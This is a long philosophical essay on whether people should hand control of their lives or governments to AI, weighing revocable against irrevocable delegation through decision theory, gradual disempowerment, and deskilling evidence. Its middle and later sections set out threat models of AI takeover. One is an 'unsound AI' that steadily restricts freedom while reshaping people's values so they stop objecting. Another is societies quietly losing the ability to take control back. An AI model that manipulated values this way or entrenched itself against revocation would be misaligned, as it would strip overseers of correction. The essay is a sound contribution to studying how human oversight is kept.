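Even if self-government and a handover were on a par, the reasons we already have would usually favour a reversible handover over a permanent one, and those reasons take priority over any we create by committing ourselves. Commitment could add support for permanence only where permanence had benefits of its own, as it might for rival states that disarm together.

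The account works much better for one adult thinking of letting AI run their affairs under an arrangement they can cancel. They may know a fair amount about the service and themselves and still find that a life with more free time and a life with more control are on a par. They could then commit to the free time because they want to spend it with their children. On Chang's view, this choice would be fully rational and more their own than letting an app take over by default.

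### Choices that AI may not recognize

Villiger argues that AI is likely to mistake options on a par for options it can rank. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for you. If you commit to tennis, you will choose it again next week, just as you would if you had always preferred it. If you drift into tennis, you may play football next week, as you might if you were indifferent. A system that learns your preferences from your behaviour therefore can't detect that the options were on a par. It might tell a school-leaver that medicine suits her better than philosophy when she could have made either the right choice by committing to it.

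Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, similarly concludes that AI agents designed to optimize several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options. In an interview for Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang said that the basic structure of today's models is wrong and that developers would have to rewire them to recognize parity.

The argument is strongest against systems that learn only from what people choose. People can also tell a language model that they are torn. Villiger sketches a way for AI to flag likely cases, such as when the options offer different kinds of value and neither is better in every respect. So engineers may be able to solve this part of the problem.

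It is less clear what an AI in charge of someone's life should do once it has recognized that their options are on a par. Villiger thinks the AI can help the person commit to one. Someone might read what a chatbot has written about medicine, recognize in it a reason they want to live by, and make that reason their own. But if they ask the chatbot which career to choose and commit to whatever it answers, their commitment isn't based on any reason of theirs. To respect this difference, an AI would have to keep returning such decisions to the person.

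Villiger says parity typically arises in life-altering choices, so people could make those themselves and still delegate most others. Chang finds parity in smaller choices too. If a beach holiday and a mountain retreat are on a par for you and you commit to the beach, you become, to that small extent, a beach person. Someone who let AI plan every holiday would lose some chances of this kind, though many people would accept that to avoid comparing hotels.

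### A vow of obedience

It is odd to shape oneself by giving up the power to do so, though Chang's definition allows it. She requires only that the chooser survive the choice and remain a person, which rules out turning into a cockroach but not living under AI. But she also thinks that creating reasons for oneself is part of being a rational agent, and people who handed over every important decision would have few chances to do that.

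The best reply comes from religious life. A nun who vows obedience lets her superiors decide where she will live and what work she will do. We don't usually think she has stopped being the author of her life. The vow may be the most important thing she has done, and she renews it in practice every time she obeys an order she dislikes. Someone might commit to living under AI in the same spirit, because they value humility or want to be free of worldly business.

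Religious vows are a good analogy for an individual who can cancel the arrangement, but a poor one for an irrevocable handover. Final vows are for life, but Catholic orders have a trial period and temporary vows first, and the Church can release people even from final vows. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples of opting is a Nicaraguan priest who had to choose between the Jesuits and a post in the Sandinista government, a choice he still had despite his vow of obedience.

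The nun's superiors also live under the rule of the order and can't rewrite it to suit themselves. She can also disobey, so her obedience is her own act. People who had irrevocably handed over control might have no effective way to disobey, and their compliance would then be little evidence of what they were committed to.

### Committing other people

A nun takes her vow only for herself, and the reasons Chang describes are likewise reasons only for the person who commits. Options that are on a par for one citizen may not be on a par for another. If someone has most reason to go on governing herself, her reasons haven't run out, and her neighbours can't change that by committing to AI.

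Groups sometimes commit. If Leeds and Lisbon are on a par for a couple, they can decide together to make their life in Lisbon, and each then has a reason to learn Portuguese. This works because both of them commit. A country that adopts a constitution over a minority's objections has to rely on something else, such as a fair vote and the minority's chance to amend the constitution later. Ji also applies the idea of opting to groups, and stresses how much people depend on institutions and chances to experiment when they form their aims. An irrevocable handover would remove some of those chances for everyone.

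Parfit's young Russian nobleman shows what can go wrong when people try to make a commitment outlast them. To stop his older self from keeping the family fortune, he signs a contract to give it away, which only his wife can revoke, and gets her to promise that she never will. Chang reports Christine Korsgaard's objection that this puts the wife in an impossible position. If the older man asks her to revoke the contract, she must wrong either him or his younger self. An AI that one generation had instructed never to give back control would be in much the same position if a later generation asked for it back.

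### Learning to value something

Callard's account starts from people who want to value something more than they yet do, which she calls aspiration. A review of her book *Aspiration* in *The Philosophical Quarterly* gives the example of Gina, a student who doesn't much enjoy classical music but has glimpsed something in it and wonders whether to take a course. She can't fully explain what she hopes to gain, because if she could, she would already value it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that people like Gina act on provisional reasons, knowing that their grasp of the value is defective and wanting to improve it.

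This might describe someone who wants to delegate to AI. Suppose a woman who has always managed everything goes on a holiday a friend has planned, and senses something good about not being in charge, though she can't say exactly what. She could let an AI system take over her diary and bills while she works at becoming less anxious about them. The AI might even help teach her. In a passage that DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" who depend on teachers and coaches because their own idea of the value is inadequate. An AI could suggest which decisions to let go of next and ask her what she had noticed.

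But the woman has to do the learning. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) distinguishes a change in values that is a person's own work from one that is done to them. If the AI quietly adjusted what the woman read and heard until she no longer cared about being in charge, she would end up with the same values without having aspired to them, as Gina would if she took a pill that made her love Brahms. Supporters of a handover also hope that AI will understand justice or the public good better than we do. That may be a good reason to consult it, but people don't come to appreciate justice because an AI has learned about it, just as Gina wouldn't come to appreciate music by sending someone else to the concerts.

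Thomason's *Aspiration*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that Callard rejects the picture of a single decision to be changed, after which the change unfolds by itself. An irrevocable handover may not fit that picture, because aspiration can include a step that one can't take back. Thomason describes how Callard's account covers having a child, which is also irreversible. Prospective parents imagine the life, read about it and spend time with other people's children, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" is one step in a longer process. They presumably go on learning what parenthood is worth for years after the birth.

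A father who comes to understand his daughter better can treat her better, but citizens who came to understand, after an irrevocable handover, what they had wanted from a government might have no way to make theirs more like it. They could still aspire to other things, such as music or friendship, and might have more time for them, but they could do that just as well under an arrangement they were able to end.

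## Choosing by the worst case

Someone with neither a commitment nor an aspiration to guide them can still ask which outcomes they most need to avoid. This takes less knowledge than calculating expected utility, because they don't need to estimate how likely each outcome is and often don't need to assign values to the better ones.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin, the rule that favoured the steak over the seafood, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People only need to rank the outcomes to use it, not put numbers on them.

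Minimax regret is a rule for people who also care about missed opportunities. The regret of an outcome is the difference between its value and the best value the person could have had in the same circumstances by choosing differently. People who follow the rule pick the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, so they do need numerical values for the outcomes.

The two rules can lead to different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Scientists disagree about why it is dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, but it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The harm to the animals counts as −5 and the death of the lake as −12.

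| Option | Only the chemical can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the council in charge of the lake should do nothing, because its worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, it should add the chemical. Its maximum regret is 7 if it does nothing and the lake dies when it could have been saved, but only 5 if it acts and harms animals for no benefit. Hansson favours maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Chisholm and Clarke favour minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

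### When maximin is reasonable

Governments have adopted a looser form of this reasoning as the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on those who propose a risky activity. Applied to AI, the Wingspread version would require supporters of a handover to show that it is safe.

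As a rule for every occasion, maximin would be absurd. Suppose one option will bring 7 or 6 and another will bring 15 or 5. Someone using maximin must take the first, even if the 15 is almost certain. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), drawing on conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when:

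- nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate of them would be extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Most homeowners would barely miss what they could have bought with the premium, but they couldn't bear to lose the house.

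An irrevocable handover to AI plausibly meets two of these conditions. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how it would go, and some possible outcomes are unacceptable. It is much less clear that people care little about the gains. A patient with an incurable disease, or the patient's family, might care about them more than anything else. People also disagree about which disasters are realistic.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution, and sketches several practices from navigation that fit our intuitions better. The reply seems right about precaution in general, but Gardiner's conditions are still a useful test of whether the worst case should settle a particular decision.

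### Three options and three states of the world

The figures below are invented. An AI system is "sound" if it would govern well. The disaster in the third column might be an engineered disease that spreads faster than any human government can respond.

| Option | AI is sound | AI is unsound | AI is sound, and a disaster comes that only it can avert | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
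| Irrevocable handover | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Revocable broad delegation | 60 | −100 | 40 | −100 | 100 |
| Keeping all control | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,100 |

Revocable delegation brings smaller gains than a handover because people restrict the AI in some ways, but if the AI proves unsound, they can stop it before it ruins them. The worst outcome of revocable delegation is −100, while each of the other options could bring −1,000, so people using maximin would choose it. People using minimax regret would choose it too. If they kept all control and the disaster came, they would lose 1,000 and miss a gain of 100, for a regret of 1,100.

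Expected utility can give a different answer. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 10% and the chance that the AI is unsound is p. The probability that the AI is sound and there is no disaster is then 0.9 − p.

- Irrevocable handover: 100 × (0.9 − p) − 1,000p + 100 × 0.1 = 100 − 1,100p
- Revocable broad delegation: 60 × (0.9 − p) − 100p + 40 × 0.1 = 58 − 160p
- Keeping all control: −1,000 × 0.1 = −100

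The handover scores higher than revocable delegation when the chance of unsound AI, p, is below about 4.5% (940p < 42). At any higher chance, revocable delegation scores highest. But this last result depends on the 10% chance of disaster. If that chance were 1%, keeping all control would score highest once the chance of unsound AI passed about 44%.

### If people cannot take the authority back

The case for revocable delegation depends entirely on its worst outcome being −100, which assumes that revocation works. If people found that the AI was unsound but could no longer remove it, they would suffer the same −1,000 as after a handover. Every option would then have a worst outcome of −1,000, and maximin would give no reason to prefer any of them.

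Delegation that people wrongly believed they could revoke would be a worse choice than the handover. It would be just as bad if the AI were unsound and less good if the AI were sound.

If revocation worked half the time, the expected value of revocable delegation with an unsound AI would be −550. The handover would then score higher than revocable delegation as long as the chance of an unsound AI was below about 8.6%, instead of 4.5%. People using maximin would have to treat a realistic possibility that revocation would fail as a certainty.

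### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Paul's visitor to Australia could list the possible outcomes of eating Vegemite but couldn't say what each was worth. In *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson (2022) argue that people facing a transformative choice often can't complete such a list, because they expect to discover outcomes they can't yet conceive of. Steele and Stefánsson call this discovery awareness growth. A new parent may discover a kind of worry they didn't know existed, as well as more joy or worry than they expected. Steele and Stefánsson think principles of rational choice can be extended to cover such choices.

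Maximin is hard to extend in this way, because nobody can identify the worst possible outcome from an incomplete list. If the handover table had a fourth column for "something nobody has thought of", people could imagine almost any outcome there for each of the three options. Each option's worst outcome would be unknown, so the rule would give no answer.

People could still use the experience of societies that made other large changes to estimate roughly how likely a surprise was, and whether it would more probably be good or bad. Option value matters here too, because even a chooser who can't name a particular danger has a reason to keep the ability to respond to one, as long as the AI's control can actually be revoked.

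### Refusing AI has a worst case too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's best-known criticism of precaution applies to some opponents of a handover, who argue as if keeping control were the safe choice. A principle that forbids every action that might cause serious harm would forbid both regulating something and leaving it alone, if both might cause such harm.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of it. Most versions cover only severe dangers, and acting and not acting are usually not equally dangerous. The worst case of banning asbestos, for instance, was not comparable to the cancers the ban prevented. But this reply is weaker for AI, because very large numbers of people could plausibly die whether humans cede control or keep it.

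*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) raises a similar difficulty about climate policy. Rawls imagined a single chooser with two well-defined options, one of which had an acceptable worst outcome. Climate policy has no single chooser, nobody knows in enough detail how to run the world's energy systems without fossil fuels, and some ways of trying may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Decisions about AI share some of these features. A government that ceded no control to AI could not make its rivals do the same, and might face dangers from their AI systems that are not in the table.

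Maximin settles the choice in the table only because there is a middle option, since it ranks a handover and keeping all control equally. The maximin choice also depends on which columns people include. If they thought the disaster that only AI could avert was too fanciful to include, the worst result of keeping control would be 0, and the maximin choice would be to keep it. If they instead dismissed the possibility of unsound AI, the maximin choice would be the handover.

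Choosing by the worst case therefore depends heavily on Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement", because we shouldn't take precautions against every catastrophe someone can imagine. In an argument about AI, each side is likely to call the other's catastrophe paranoid. They could make progress by asking what would have to happen for each disaster to occur, but they would then be discussing how likely it was.

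### Ignoring probabilities

Maximin gives the same answer whether the chance of unsound AI is one in two or one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi objected to this disregard for probability in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), his review of Rawls's book. If engineers could show that the chance was one in a billion, it would be unreasonable to give up a cure for cancer to avoid that risk.

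Gardiner would answer that maximin applies only when nobody has reliable probabilities. The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks we don't need maximin even then, because we can treat all the outcomes as equally likely and calculate expected utility. With a probability of one third for each column, the handover scores about −267, revocable delegation 0 and keeping all control about −333, so we would choose revocable delegation, as we would under maximin.

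But the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they listed 30 ways for AI to be sound, one way for it to be unsound and one disaster, the chance of unsound AI would fall to 1 in 32, or about 3%, and the handover would look like the better choice, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. The underlying mistake is to treat the real world like a casino, where the odds are known, which Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy.

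*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) offers a compromise that uses probabilities but gives worse outcomes more weight. In Buchak's theory, a person starts from the worst outcome of an option and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected utility, that weight is the chance of getting at least that improvement. A cautious person might use the square of the chance instead. If there is a 3% chance that AI is unsound, the chance of avoiding the −1,000 is 0.97, and its square is 0.9409. The handover is then worth −1,000 + 0.9409 × 1,100, or about 35, compared with 67 in the ordinary calculation.

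The next table applies both methods, again with a 10% chance of the disaster.

| Chance that AI is unsound | Handover, expected utility | Revocable delegation, expected utility | Handover, cautious weights | Revocable delegation, cautious weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 89 | 56 | 78 | 53 |
| 3% | 67 | 53 | 35 | 47 |
| 10% | −10 | 42 | −109 | 26 |

If the chance of unsound AI is 3%, a cautious person would choose revocable delegation, while someone using ordinary expected utility would choose the handover. With these weights, the cautious person would choose the handover only if that chance were below about 2.4%. They would therefore accept it at 1%, unlike someone using maximin.

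Buchak thinks that people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, and that these differences matter most in one-time gambles that could go very badly. An irrevocable handover is such a gamble. She also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Officials deciding for a whole population, including people not yet born, would then need much stronger evidence that an AI was sound than someone delegating only their own affairs would.

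The weakness of her approach is that it still needs probabilities, though rough ones may be enough. In this example, people should reject the handover whether they put the chance of unsound AI at 5% or 40%, with either set of weights.

### Worst by whose values?

An unsound AI might keep people alive and healthy while steadily restricting their freedom and raising them not to mind. People who now care about freedom might value that outcome at −1,000, but by the values they would hold after years under the AI, it might be worth 80. If the other figures stayed the same, the handover's worst outcome would be worth 80 by those later values, and anyone who used them to apply maximin would choose the handover.

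There is a case for using present values here, even for someone who would give later ones considerable weight in choosing a career. People adopt a worst-case rule to protect themselves, but if the rule judges outcomes by their later values, it can't protect them from an outcome that changes those values so that they no longer object to it.

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon's work on climate change suggests another reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that we should not impose conditions on future generations that we could not agree to and that would undermine the possibility of justice. If we apply her test to AI, it would not be enough that people born after a handover might accept their condition, because those who imposed it would also have to be able to accept it.

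But people have often been wrong about what was worst. Many Europeans in 1600 would have considered widespread religious toleration a disaster, but most of their descendants are glad of it. If each generation could permanently prevent whatever it most feared, it would also prevent some improvements.

Present values have the strongest claim to guide a choice when people with very different values would agree that an outcome was terrible. Extinction is the clearest example, since nobody would be left to change their mind about it. Present values have a weaker claim when people already disagree, as Ruth and Omar would about a life without decisions. In such cases, a society has some reason to choose an arrangement that its successors can change. People who inherited revocable delegation could extend it if they thought their grandparents had been too fearful, or end it if they thought them reckless.

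### Worst-case reasoning in public documents

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) bases this call on a coming "tipping point", when AI could improve itself without human direction in ways people might not be able to control.

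Burnham's evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces the exchange in which Burnham read from the institute's letter to a committee of MPs. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found significant limitations in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

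This is close to the situation Gardiner describes, with an unacceptable outcome and no reliable probabilities. Without such proof, it is also hard to see how anyone could show that the chance of unsound AI was below 4.5%, or whatever the true threshold is. But Burnham does not meet the condition of caring little about gains. He told the committee he wanted the greatest possible benefit from AI, and mentioned health research and productivity.

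He can consistently want both if "control" means the power to intervene. The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI does what we want and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Read this way, his principle rules out an irrevocable handover but allows a good deal of delegation that can be revoked. The word "always" goes further than his evidence, since the institute was describing AI's current course and current safety methods. It may still suit a treaty, because governments could agree to it without first agreeing on the odds.

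In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a more limited use of the worst case. They write that humanity needn't get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does "need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". They ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right. They reason that training is still imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Unlike Burnham, they limit this priority to the current period of AI development.

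They do not apply the same caution to everything. They say being unhelpful is never trivially safe, and that the risks of an overcautious Claude are as real to them as those of a harmful one. This resembles Gardiner's restricted use of maximin, in which people choose by the worst case only where an error would be unacceptable, and weigh benefits against drawbacks in other decisions.

Anthropic's decision to build such systems at all is harder to reconcile with worst-case reasoning. Askell and colleagues call it "a calculated bet" and argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who focus on safety to be at the frontier. Someone using maximin would ask whether building powerful AI could lead to an irrecoverable mistake. The bet is easier to defend if others would build equally dangerous systems anyway, because the worst outcome would then be possible whatever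 Anthropic did. If others would not build them, or would do so much later, Anthropic would be adding to the risk it wants humanity to avoid.

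## Delegating in small steps, and whether the steps can be reversed

A society might hope to avoid mistakes it couldn't recover from by handing over authority a little at a time. It could let AI set the bus timetables, then run the buses, then plan the roads, and stop if anything went wrong. Perhaps no single step would change anyone's values much or give them a very unfamiliar experience. If so, no step would be a transformative choice, and people could decide on each one in the ordinary way.

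### Cutting a big decision down to size

Ullmann-Margalit suggested making big decisions gradually, as couples do by living together before they marry. The chooser replaces one large step with several smaller ones that they can undo. Living together gives each partner some idea of what married life would be like and who they would be in it. Someone who is offered a professorship in a country they have never visited can arrange to teach there for a term first, and then perhaps for a year with their family. By the time they have to decide about the permanent post, it will probably no longer seem like a big decision.

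The strategy makes the change less abrupt and leaves a way back. It also produces evidence, because the professor learns from the term whether to try the year. Similarly, someone who has let an AI system run their diary for a year knows a fair amount about what it would be like to let it run their finances, so they don't have to rely on strangers' accounts or forecasts.

In *Second-Order Decisions*, which grew out of a paper he wrote with Ullmann-Margalit, Sunstein (2023) argues that small, reversible steps suit people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected consequences. He cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's computer experiments, in which participants tried to help the inhabitants of an imaginary region by drilling wells, immunizing children or improving the care of cattle. Most eventually caused calamities because they didn't foresee how one change would affect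 everything else. The few who succeeded took small steps they could undo. Handing government to AI would also be an intervention in a complex system, so this is a good argument for going slowly.

Some choices, such as having a child, can't be split into smaller steps. Handing control to AI should be easier to split than most big decisions, because governing consists of thousands of separate tasks. Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes a related strategy, "hedge clipping", in which people advance gradually while limiting the harm they could suffer, as emigrants do when they arrange housing before they leave. Someone delegating to AI could similarly keep some savings that the system can't access.

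### Evidence from couples

Ullmann-Margalit's own example gives some reason for caution. Many people believe that living together tests a relationship and so makes a later marriage more likely to last. Stanley reports in *Why Doesn’t Living Together Before Marrying Decrease the Risk of Divorce?* that decades of research do not show this benefit. One explanation is selection, meaning that couples who live together first may already differ from those who don't. The other is inertia. According to the Institute for Family Studies, an American group that promotes marriage, moving in together makes it much harder to separate but doesn't, on average, make couples more dedicated to a future together. Some people may therefore marry a partner they would have left if they hadn't lived together.

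Selection could account for much of the pattern, so these findings don't establish that living together harms marriages. But inertia is still a problem for the small-steps strategy. Over time, a couple learns more about whether they should stay together, but they also take on commitments, such as a lease or a dog, that make it harder to separate. The institute thinks the risk is lower for couples who were already clear that they meant to marry, which suggests that people should decide what a trial is for before they begin it.

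A firm that lets AI do its accounts for a trial year may dismiss its accountants. At the end of the year, the firm will know much more about the AI system, but it may have no accountants left to replace the system.

### The self-torturer

A series of steps can also end badly even when people judge each step correctly. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back down.

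Every week it seems reasonable to advance, because he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. If he always does so, he ends up with $10 million and in such pain that he would return all the money to have the device turned off. His preferences form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one before it, up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) quotes Quinn's comparison with eating, where one more bite gives pleasure without visibly changing anyone's figure, but very many bites do change it.

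The self-torturer is in some ways better placed than a society delegating to AI. Each week, before deciding, he can try out all the settings, so he knows what setting 1,000 feels like. A society cannot briefly try out full AI government before deciding. The self-torturer's preferences also stay the same, whereas people's judgments about AI may shift with each step.

Supporters of small steps can reply that his trouble comes from never being able to turn the dial down. If he could, he would turn it up until it hurt and then turn it back a little. This reply is good as long as people can still go back. But if each step slightly reduces their ability to do so, the puzzle returns, because at each step people will accept a barely noticeable loss of that ability for a noticeable benefit.

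### Fixing a stopping point

The usual solution is for the self-torturer to decide at the start where he will stop, say at 300. But it is hard to explain why he should stop there when 301 would feel the same and pay another $10,000. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, reports two answers. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan still binds someone who correctly anticipated all the facts when making it. Michael Bratman argued that the self-torturer should expect to regret abandoning his plan, because keeping to it is his best chance of avoiding a slide into unacceptable pain.

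White objects that a man who ends up at 1,000 without ever making a plan has also acted irrationally. White proposes judging the man by the plans it would have been reasonable to make, whether or not he made one. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Raffman, whose solution White also discusses, think the man doesn't need an exact stopping point. His goal of a fairly painless life is vague, so no single advance defeats it, and his mistake is the whole series of advances. They compare him to someone who surfs the web when they have a memo to write. One more second of surfing never matters, but they must stop in time to finish the memo.

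White's objection seems right as a point about rationality. For a government, though, an explicit limit is much more useful than a resolution to stop in good time, because ministers change and each could leave it to the next one to stop. Under White's proposal, officials who had gone too far also couldn't excuse themselves by saying that nobody had set a limit, if any sensible government would have set one.

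Sunstein, who otherwise favours small steps, recommends fixed rules when steps that are each rational would do harm together. He mentions smokers who allow themselves cigarettes only after dinner. He thinks a looser presumption, with exceptions for special occasions, may work better for fudge brownies. Exceptions would be more dangerous with AI, because the supporters of each new step could probably find something special about it.

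### The eighth step

Suppose a society's ability to take back control starts at 100 and each step of delegation reduces it by 10. If it falls below 30, any attempt to take back control will fail.

| Steps taken | Ability left | Could people take back control? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 5 | 50 | Yes |
| 6 | 40 | Yes |
| 7 | 30 | Yes, but only just |
| 8 | 20 | No |

The eighth step looks just like the seventh. It saves as much money and takes away the same 10 points, and nobody knows that the line is at 30. People notice no change when they cross it, because the buses still run. Unlike the self-torturer, who at least feels pain, they will discover what they have lost only if they try to go back.

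Experience from the first seven steps may even mislead people. By then the AI has a long record of good work, which makes the eighth step look safer than the first. But the danger depends on how well people could do the work without the AI, which the record doesn't measure.

A fixed limit can help even if nobody knows exactly where the line is. If experts are confident that it lies somewhere between 10 and 50 steps, a society that stops after five will be safe wherever in that range the line falls. It will miss the benefits of the sixth and seventh steps, which would also have been safe.

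However, stopping may not be enough. The self-torturer's dial stays where he leaves it, but people who know how to work without AI retire or forget how. If the society's ability dropped by 2 points a year even without further delegation, it would fall from 50 to below 30 in the eleventh year.

Steps that people could reverse separately may also be impossible to reverse together. Suppose a city has handed its electricity, water and buses to the same AI system and keeps 20 engineers who could run any of them by hand. Running one service by hand takes 15 engineers, so the city could reverse any one handover. But if the AI develops a fault that affects all three services, the city will need 45 engineers at once.

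### How economy, culture and state could push one another

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could lose control in this way without any AI system trying to seize it. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, people would lose the influence the roles give them, and would then find it harder to get their way by voting or by choosing what to buy.

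The process might begin with competition, because a firm that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals and might lose business to them. As AI replaced workers, less money would go to wages, so ordinary customers would have less say over what firms produced. Governments would raise more of their revenue by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to keep citizens productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Companies enriched by AI could pay to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. And as AI provided more of people's news, entertainment and companionship, people would give up more by avoiding it.

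Fixing one part of this could weaken another. If the state supported everyone who lost their jobs to AI, it would protect their incomes. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. If the state regulated AI's influence on culture, it would gain power over what citizens read and watch, and so over how they judged the state.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and students have less reason to invest in learning a kind of work once they expect AI to take it over. In the example above, a society could lose some of its ability to go back as soon as officials announced the next step, before they had delegated anything. Nobody yet knows at what point people critically lose influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as a question for research.

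The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people would notice they were losing influence and could use AI to resist. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, citizens could ask them whether they were losing influence and how to keep it. It is hard to see why people with excellent advisers would carelessly give up something they cared about. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they could answer that noticing is not enough, because if only one country held back from delegating to AI, it might keep its citizens in charge and still fall behind the others.

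The dispute is then largely about whether better advice would help firms and countries agree to hold back together. It might, since AI could help draft such agreements and check that everyone kept them. The objection therefore makes the outcome look less likely, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which has large oil revenues but remains a democracy, probably partly because it was one before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, although Norway still needs citizens to staff its army and courts.

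### What happens to skill

Some of the best evidence about what people lose when they work with AI comes from doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in total.

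Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall, so the true effect could be quite small or considerably larger. In an analysis that included patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were about 31% lower after exposure to AI. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

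Since the study compared two periods, something else that changed between them may explain part of the fall. There is also evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI. Doctors might learn from software that keeps pointing out what they have missed. Hospitals should therefore measure the risk of losing skill rather than assume the loss is inevitable.

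The Polish doctors could still examine patients without AI, so their hospitals could have withdrawn it. But lost skill can make reversal unattractive long before it becomes impossible. Suppose a faulty update reduced the detection rate with AI to 25%. If the doctors had kept their original skill, their rate without AI would have been 28.4%, and the hospital should have switched the AI off. But their rate without AI had fallen to 22.4%, so in the short run the hospital would be right to keep the AI, even though detection was better before it was introduced.

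### Systems that governments have withdrawn

Governments have sometimes withdrawn automated systems. In 2020, after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams, an algorithm helped to set A-level grades in England. It gave many pupils lower grades than their teachers had recommended, and the pupils protested. Within days, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' grades. It could do this quickly because the teachers had already submitted them.

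Australia took much longer to abandon its "Robodebt" scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income and often got them wrong. It kept the scheme going for more than three years despite many complaints, and eventually had to refund hundreds of thousands of people. Those people were mostly poor and had to challenge their debts one by one, whereas the pupils all received their grades on the same day and could protest together.

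Both cases suggest that people can reverse task delegation, at least once the harm becomes visible. They provide much less evidence about broad delegation, because each system did one job inside a government that people otherwise ran, and the journalists, lawyers and ministers who helped end it did not depend on it for their own work.

### Keeping a way back

First, enough people must still be able to do the work. A hospital could have its endoscopists examine some patients without AI every week. But the doctors in the Polish centres were still performing colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so a little regular practice may not be enough. The hospital would have to keep measuring how well its doctors did without AI, and give them more practice or reduce the use of AI if they got worse.

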